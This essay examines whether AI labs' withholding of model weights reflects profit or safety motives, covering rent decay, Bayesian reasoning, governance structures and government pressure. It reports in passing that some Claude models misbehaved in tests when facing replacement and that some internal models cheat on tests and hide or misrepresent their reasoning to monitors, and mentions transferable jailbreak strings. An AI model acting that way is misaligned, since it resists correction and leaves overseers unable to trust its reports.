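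Meta gave openly commercial reasons for releasing its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones. The Llama licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept its largest rivals from benefiting automatically. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. By then it was also spending enormous sums to catch up with the leading labs, so it could hope for more rent. Because expected harm and expected rent had both risen, we can't tell from the retreat which mattered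 more to Zuckerberg.

Elon Musk's company xAI has released models after they were out of date. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, a few weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk's stated policy was to open each version once its successor was fully ready. Under that policy, release depends on a model's commercial age, so a dangerous model would qualify as easily as a harmless one. The Grok 2.5 licence forbade using the model to train other general-purpose models, which protected some of the rent xAI could still earn from it.

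Moonshot reduced *H* before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so on this test Moonshot gave up much less performance for safety than it had gained since the last release. It published the weights on 4 November. Its rent from selling access may also have been smaller than its popularity suggested, because a company that turns customers away for lack of computing power loses less when some of them run the model elsewhere.

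Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better for biology, where that knowledge is more specialised, than for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. AE Studio, which worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM, said in a press release about its own work that a model released without a category of dangerous knowledge behaved as if it had never learned it, even after simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. If the method works on large models, it would weaken the safety argument for keeping an otherwise harmless model closed.

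### How the rent shrinks

A model loses commercial value quickly because competitors offer the same ability for less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. In one example, answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

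A hypothetical model illustrates the effect on *R*. It earns revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year at launch, and that rate then falls as fast as the market price of the model's capabilities. At Epoch's rate of decline, the model's remaining revenue totals about $390 million at launch, $30 million a year later and $2.3 million after two years. These figures are upper limits on the rent, because the company has to pay for the computers that run the model.

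Other estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on performance level. Another study it cites found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. At the slowest of these rates, the hypothetical model would still have about $82 million of revenue ahead of it after two years. Customers may also stay with an old model because switching is inconvenient. But even $82 million would be small for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

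A free old model could also take customers from the company's newer ones. This loss is probably small too, because the customers most likely to leave don't need the newest abilities and already have free alternatives. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

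The other terms shrink as well. Few people want a two-year-old model when a better one is free, so releasing it would bring the company little attention and the public little benefit. It would usually add less harm for the same reason. With all four terms close to zero, even a minor expense such as a lawyer's time can determine whether the company releases the model, and a company may keep an old model private because nobody there has a strong reason to publish it.

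### What withholding a model shows about motive

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. For a withheld model, the *evidence ratio* is the probability that profit-seeking leaders would withhold it divided by the probability that sincere safety advocates would. Multiplying an observer's earlier odds that the leaders are profit-seeking rather than sincere by this ratio gives the updated odds.

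A frontier model has high rent and high expected harm, so both kinds of leader would nearly always withhold it. If each would withhold it 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an observer who started with even odds should keep them. Gurley could therefore be right about Anthropic's motive, but its refusal to publish its newest models is not evidence that he is.

A profit-seeker has little to lose by releasing an old, harmless model but also little to gain, and might withhold it 90% of the time. Someone who worries about harm and values public access might withhold it only 40% of the time, because they see no harm in releasing it. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

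| Model | Profit-seekers withhold it | Safety advocates withhold it | Ratio if the company withholds it | Ratio if the company releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Old and harmless | 90% | 40% | 2.25 to 1 for profit | 6 to 1 for safety |
| Old and harmless, with other good reasons to keep it | 90% | 75% | 1.2 to 1 for profit | 2.5 to 1 for safety |

With a ratio of 2.25, withholding a model moves an observer from even odds to a 69% belief in the profit explanation, which is a real change but far from proof. Releasing a model would be more informative, moving the same observer to an 86% belief in the safety explanation, because profit-seeking labs would rarely release one.

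A single policy against publishing weights probably covers all the old models a company withholds, so withholding six of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Multiplying the ratio for each model would give odds of about 130 to 1 for profit, but that would be valid only if the company had decided on each one independently. There are also other possible explanations, since leaders may care about both profit and safety or may never have discussed the question.

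### What Anthropic and OpenAI give away

Anthropic publishes a good deal other than weights. In 2024 it introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software and data. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers using the standard a year later, when Anthropic gave it to a foundation that OpenAI had helped to set up. The protocol is a textbook complement to Claude, which is more useful if it can reach a customer's files and programs. More developers will build those connections if a competitor of theirs doesn't control the standard, so a company that wanted only profit would also have published the protocol and given it away.

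Anthropic has also published safety tools. In Petri, which it launched in October 2025, one AI model tests another in scenarios that might lead it to deceive or to help with something harmful, and a third model scores the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would trust the results. Petri fits both explanations, because a company gives up almost no economic rent by giving away a test, and it gains from the test's wide use if its models do well on it. Releasing safety tools is also the kind of openness Bostrom thought most likely to be beneficial.

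Anthropic has published software that partly reconstructs the steps a model takes to reach an answer (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outsiders can use it on popular open-weight models but not on Claude, because the method needs access to a model's internal workings. Outside research of this kind therefore depends on weights that other companies have published. Releasing an old Claude model could let outsiders study it this way too, which counts towards *M* for anyone who cares about safety research.

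OpenAI publishes the weights of some models, but not those of the older models that made it famous. It shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and never released their weights. When it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive "to give to some historians in the future". GPT-4 was one of the models Gupta's petition had asked for.

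OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for release instead of publishing an existing model. The larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, or about $4 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI may have thought that was a cheap way to avoid exposing its older work. But the new models were also better for users. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and is worse than many models that fit on a laptop, while the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre chip.

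Small models that are still on sale would be a better test than old ones, because some have low expected harm but still earn rent. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under its ordinary safety standard, because it judged that the model didn't need the stricter protections it applied to its larger models. A leader who cared only about harm would have much less reason to keep Haiku closed than to keep Mythos closed. Anthropic keeps both closed and charges for Haiku, which suggests that rent matters to it. This is unsurprising, since the company has to pay for its research, and it may still sincerely fear releasing the larger models.

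### The retired Claude models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has offered publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons for worrying about retiring models. Users become attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic also thinks the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative reason.

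Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of running them grow roughly in line with the number it offers. Claude Opus 3, launched in March 2024 and formally retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its website can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. The company also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for its essays, because its responses in an interview about its retirement included a request for a way to share its "musings". Anthropic's developer page *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

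Publishing the weights would achieve some of these aims at almost no running cost to Anthropic. Anyone attached to an old model could pay to run it, and researchers could study it more thoroughly than through an API. Neither the preservation commitment nor the Opus 3 announcement mentions this option. The closest thing to a reason against it is Amodei's general argument about the risks of open weights.

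That argument is weak for the Claude 3 models. Anthropic said at their launch that its tests had found "negligible potential for catastrophic risk at this time", and far more capable open-weight models have appeared since. Amodei calls harmless open-weight models a public good, and Opus 3 seems to fit that description. Anthropic's refusal to release its weights therefore supports the critics more than anything the company does with its newest models.

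Still, several explanations have nothing to do with shutting out competitors or apply to sincere and cynical leaders alike.

- **Current methods.** Weights and the code that runs them reveal a model's size and design, and Anthropic's current models may share parts of that design. This matters less each year, as staff change jobs and other labs publish their own methods, but outsiders can't tell how much of Opus 3 survives in today's Claude.
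- **Attacks on newer models.** Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed to break the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on closed ones too. They worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude, perhaps because the developers of one of the open models had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. An old Claude would give attackers a much closer relative of the current one to practise on.
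- **Copyright.** Anyone with a model's weights can measure how much of a particular book it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, so its lawyers would probably advise against inviting more such research.
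- **The model's own interests.** A company that thinks its models might have morally relevant preferences could hesitate to give strangers a copy they can alter however they like. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, but it would fit the newsletter.

A model that Anthropic itself no longer offers may also still earn money elsewhere, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run.

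The strongest of these explanations is probably that releasing an old model could help people attack newer ones, because it gives safety advocates a reason to withhold a model that is harmless by itself. Its strength depends on how well such attacks carry over from one Claude model to the next, which only Anthropic could test. With explanations this plausible, the last row of the table seems closer to the truth than the middle one, and the withholding of the Claude 3 models is only slight evidence for the profit explanation.

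Anthropic could better distinguish itself from a company that simply guards its property by stating what tests a retired model would have to pass before the company published it, or by explaining why no test would be enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, noted that the promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it disappears and keep them until they are safe to release. This commitment would require almost nothing from a sincere lab while it is in business.

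### Models too dangerous to sell

A lab that sells access to a model without releasing its weights can normally keep both its rent and some control over misuse, so withholding the weights is weak evidence of whether the lab is motivated by money or safety. The two motives favor different choices if the lab's leaders think a model is too dangerous even to sell access to. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse but gives up the revenue.

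*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely offer the internal models to the public, even as a service. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also teaches it to cheat, and some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

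These accounts are anonymous, but they make it harder to dismiss talk of danger as marketing, because the employees were telling a reporter about a problem that could reduce the value of their own shares. They are not the leaders who decide, however, and some told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

A decision not to sell a finished model would be better evidence about the leaders. If profit-seekers would withhold such a model 20% of the time and safety advocates 80%, safety advocates would be four times as likely to make that decision. But a lab can also profit from a model it doesn't sell. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to offer an internal model called Model 2 to outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic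 described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains, so its absence from the market is no evidence of restraint. Keeping a model private could even widen a lab's lead, because competitors would have no access to its outputs for distillation.

Both companies have looked for ways to sell part of what a model can do. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of the people Mills spoke to would go further, keeping the most capable models inside the labs and selling outsiders narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would recover much of the lost revenue, and would again make it hard to tell whether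 a lab was withholding a model out of caution or for commercial reasons.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's launches. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. As an example, the spokesperson cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Such a delay costs money and has no obvious commercial benefit, so it is some evidence of sincerity, although the company didn't say how long the delay lasted.

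Today's models will also be worse tests of motive when they are old. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, on sale until at least November 2027. By the time it retires, its rent will probably have shrunk much as Opus 3's did, but it will be just as able to help an attacker. Unless equally capable models are freely available by then, or defences have improved a great deal, a sincere safety advocate would have as much reason to keep it closed as a company that wants only profit.

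## Who has the power to release a lab's models

Amodei could probably get the weights of Claude Opus 3 posted if he decided that the model was harmless and the public should have it, and if nobody objected. Altman could probably do the same with GPT-4. But directors, investors, business partners and government officials might all object, and several of them could stop the release. Hardly anyone could make either man publish a model he wanted to keep.

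### Chief executives and boards

Executives make most of the decisions about models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to launch. Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a decision.

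A board can still overrule or replace a chief executive. If the directors wanted to give a model away, their main legal worry would be the shareholders. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who gave away its most valuable asset would invite a lawsuit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room, since they can argue that the gift served the company's public purpose. Delaware law protects their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

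Only shareholders can enforce that purpose in court, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price in Anthropic's November 2026 public share sale, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A fairly small investor could therefore sue a benefit corporation for granting Gupta's petition, though Gupta could not have sued one for refusing it.

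### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit without investors. Its founding certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is probably the closest either company has come to a duty to release its models, though the phrase "when applicable" left the choice to the directors.

In 2019 the non-profit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped their returns, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and advised them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors, and put the mission ahead of the investors. On paper, the directors during the November 2023 crisis could therefore have ordered the release Gupta wanted, unless a contract forbade it.

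In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the corporation, can appoint and remove all of its directors, and can veto major transactions. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, use the term *mission guardians* for people in this position, whom investors did not appoint and who can put a company's mission above profit. On matters of safety and security, the corporation's directors must ignore the investors' interests.

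Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can directly halt the launch of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. That would cover a plan to publish weights. This power doesn't let the committee order a launch, so if the Foundation wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4, it would have to persuade the corporation's directors or replace them.

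Most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also on the corporation's board. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, who attends the corporation's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

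Besides the overlap, the Foundation's stake in the company gives it a reason to protect the company's revenue. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, and the Foundation plans to spend such money on medical research and on making society more resilient to AI. Its directors could sincerely conclude that the public would gain more from the money than from the weights. In the release inequality, they would then count lost rent as a cost to the mission.

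### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and has the right to use its technology. During the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. He added that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to keep developing the technology, not just to sell the existing products.

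Until October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models did not extend to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system. Under the revised agreement, an independent panel has to confirm any announcement that OpenAI has done so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run to 2032 and include models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. Microsoft also received about 27% of the new OpenAI corporation.

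A licence that only lets Microsoft use a model doesn't forbid OpenAI to publish it, because Microsoft would still have its copy after everyone else had one too. But the seller of an exclusive licence promises not to give anyone else the same rights, and publishing the weights gives them to everybody. Microsoft announced in 2020 that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, one of the models in Gupta's petition. A board that published GPT-3 in 2023 would therefore probably have broken a contract, whatever its members thought about safety or competition.

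In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which also suggests that their earlier contract had restricted such releases. OpenAI had published the gpt-oss models two months before, presumably with Microsoft's agreement, since Microsoft offered them to its own customers on the same day. In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, which weakens Microsoft's grounds for objecting to a release. The full contract is not public, so the capability criteria may still apply.

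While OpenAI is in business, publishing its models would probably hurt Microsoft less than it would hurt OpenAI. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would lose some value, but more companies would want to rent Microsoft's computers to run the published models. If OpenAI collapsed, those shares would be worth little whether or not the weights were published, while Microsoft's licence could make it one of the few companies able to sell OpenAI's models. Publishing the weights would then give Amazon and Google the same models. Microsoft would therefore have the most reason to block a release in a collapse, which is the case Gupta had in mind.

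The licence also fills a gap in the critics' argument, because a barrier to entry could still protect a licensee after the lab has stopped trading. And if Microsoft kept the models running, OpenAI's last directors could tell themselves that the technology would survive even if they published nothing.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its initial public offering. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion, and got very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's S-1 registration statement, filed on 26 October, divides its stock into five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

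| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% in total, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
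| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share gives them a majority on almost everything that goes to a general vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that majority. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep the controlling vote.

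Public investors gain real influence only when no majority of the founders can agree on how to vote, because the Class F share then follows the public's Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against it. The founders' 50.1% then splits in the same proportion, and the proposal fails. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. Until then, two people could be enough to control it, since two are a majority of three.

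Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later. The trust now chooses four of seven. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, choose none.

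The trust has a majority on the seven-seat board only if it fills all four of its seats. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of them had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. In early October the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the charter then let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. If he had wanted to publish an old model and the trust's three directors had opposed him, he could have won with the votes of the investors' director and his sister Daniela, the company's president. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's side would have won by four votes to three.

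Anthropic's charter at the time also required it to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone, so this requirement should cover public releases. Loops thinks the notice is meant to give the trust time to have its directors stop the transfer.

### Who can overrule the trust

Some accounts overstate the trust's power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported four days before Anthropic filed the S-1 that the trust could stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies in the filing that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can choose directors and give advice. To stop a release, they would need the directors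 they chose to agree, and those directors also have a duty to weigh the shareholders' interests.

Another difference is who can get rid of the trust. Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Loops could not find this provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The shares that Anthropic created for its stock-market listing change who could use such a switch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't outvote the founders on anything.

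The people best placed to overrule Anthropic's trust are therefore the managers it is supposed to oversee and the staff who work for them. The employees' votes are a check on the founders, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But both groups own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they would have a financial reason to object if the trust tried to give away a valuable model. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Even after giving away 80% of that, a founder would have $4 billion to protect, and the charities that received the rest might not welcome the release either.

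The founders helped choose the first trustees, who now elect their own successors. Anthropic states in its S-1 that it intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the head of a national security think tank, and a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for work in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance. Such trustees may be no more eager than the managers to publish a model, but they may also be less likely to notice a dangerous launch.

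The trust will matter more once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If someone uncommitted to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. For now, the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule that the nominating committee must be independent, and Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

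### Investors and staff

Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money. This threat is weaker at Anthropic than at most start-ups, because the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed the S-1, according to Mowshowitz. But it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal. A board that published the newest Claude would risk the money it had promised to suppliers, who don't have to consider the company's public benefit.

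The S-1 also contains a legal reason for caution. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic lists the risk that people who sue the company could cite its statements about the dangers of AI. Amodei has said repeatedly that nobody can withdraw a published model. If Anthropic published one and a criminal used it to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would quote him. His warnings raise the legal cost of a release whether or not he means them, so a lab that has warned about AI for years has less freedom to release its models than one that never has.

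Employees have few formal powers over a release, but they have leverage because a lab can't easily replace them. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. Many employees own shares, which gives them a reason to oppose a free release of the company's best model. Others might resign over a release they thought was reckless.

An employee could also copy a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Labs have since made this harder. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and require more than one person to approve access to them. These measures protect against theft, but they also mean that a chief executive who suddenly decided to release the weights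 would need colleagues' help.

### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Most critics of arrangements like these expect the guardians to give in. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argued that AI companies with a social mission tend to drift towards profit, perhaps inevitably. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, the note treats employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than the mission. Other scholars they cite add that investors can withhold the next round of funding, business partners can withhold computing power, and a founder can be too valuable to lose. A guardian can veto a decision but usually can't run the company without these people.

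Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they think the danger of guardians doing too much has had too little attention. Investors can judge an ordinary director by the share price and replace a bad one. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no comparable measure, so nobody can write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it, and in some companies nobody can dismiss them. Guardians may then act on their own reading of the mission in a way that hurts both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They have found only three companies whose guardians can override investors in pursuit of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

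Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for progressive politics, in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the subsidiary's eleven board seats and choose their own successors. These directors looked after the social mission and the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. The directors had some successes in that time, including, by their own account, stopping Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

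In July 2021 the directors had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had $111 million in shares. Unilever's stock fell by as much as 6% that month, which took almost $10 billion off its market value of about $150 billion. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently. His licence would otherwise have expired at the end of that year, so the directors' attempt to stop sales in the territories ended up making them permanent.

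That reversal is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own mission. The evidence that they hurt investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time, and the news report they cite for the fall in the share price attributed it to rising commodity costs. New York's holding was less than 0.1% of the company, so its sale can't have moved the price much. Nor did the directors come away with nothing. In a settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million for donations to human rights groups and to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years, though the two sides later fought over both promises. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

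Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the second case of double trouble. Its directors fired Altman in 2023, apparently in part for safety reasons, nearly wiped out the investors and then lost control. Several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. But an independent review, which Stokel-Walker cites, found that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. The amoral drift thesis explains the outcome at least as well, since the directors gave in to staff and investors within days.

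Anthropic's trust has had no public clash with the founders or investors. Fried and Reiter would expect this, because the kill switch discourages trustees from drastic action. Believers in amoral drift would expect it too, because trustees who never resist cause no clashes. The S-1 gives the drift thesis some support. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and he notes that most of the slowdown Amodei had called for depends on the whole industry taking part. But the company turned down military business over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The founders made that decision, so it shows that a company can put its mission before revenue, but not that its guardians made it do so.

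Three companies are too few to settle the matter. If every such company had the same chance of a breakdown, two breakdowns in three would be unsurprising whether that chance was 9% or 99%, or anything in between. The two theories are also compatible. Guardians who rarely use their power may misjudge its limits when they do, which is one of the explanations Fried and Reiter offer for the Ben & Jerry's directors. Those directors had authority over the brand, but Unilever controlled the business and could hand it to the licensee without them. Similarly, a veto by OpenAI's guardians protects much less as long as Microsoft has its own rights to the models.

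Publishing a model's weights in defiance of management would be an extreme case of a guardian doing too much. Unilever reversed the ice cream decision in less than a year, but nobody could reverse the release of a model. Shareholders could not use a kill switch in time, because organising a vote takes weeks and posting a file takes hours. Investors who understand this have a strong reason to prefer guardians who can only block decisions, which is mostly the kind OpenAI and Anthropic have. These guardians might stop a reckless launch, but they are poorly placed to release a model that greedy managers want to keep.

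Fried and Reiter mention companies with a controlling mission body and no outside investors, including Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla. Mozilla grew out of the browser code that Netscape published in 1998, and it still gives away its Firefox browser and the source code. It has no shareholders to sue it and gets most of its revenue from deals with search engines. An AI lab with the same structure could approve a release much more easily, but it would have trouble raising the money to train a frontier model.

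### What a government can forbid or demand

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. This showed that the government can decide who may use a model even when the company keeps the weights and sells only access. A company under such an order could hardly publish the weights, because foreigners could then download them.

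American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone may download. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of advanced models that covered closed models but not open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Under rules of this kind, a lab could in theory escape the controls on a model by publishing it. A lab with American customers and government contracts is unlikely to try this with a model that officials have already called dangerous, and an order aimed at that model could forbid publication anyway.

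The government has also tried to make Anthropic supply a model on terms the company didn't want. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. The Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law.

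The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic cites that same control as a reason for keeping its models closed. A military that wants a model its supplier can't alter or switch off has a reason to prefer open weights, or at least a private copy. Government pressure could therefore push a lab to hand over a model's weights without making a public release any more likely.

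An order to publish a model for everyone would be a much bigger step. American regulators have more experience ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made a photo app called Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The nearest precedent for a forced release is probably the 1956 antitrust settlement that required AT&T to license its existing patents to other companies free of charge. Those patents were already public, so competitors gained permission to use inventions they could already read about. An order to publish a model's weights would force the lab to reveal a secret, and the court would have to balance the benefit to competitors against the possibility that the lab was right about the danger of release.

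## OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

The crisis behind Gupta's petition is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a failing safety-focused lab would publish its models. Several members of OpenAI's non-profit board had long been interested in AI safety, the company kept its best model, GPT-4, secret, and for a few days almost all its employees seemed likely to leave. Most of the evidence about what the directors considered comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed against the company and Altman in 2024.

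### From the firing to Altman's return

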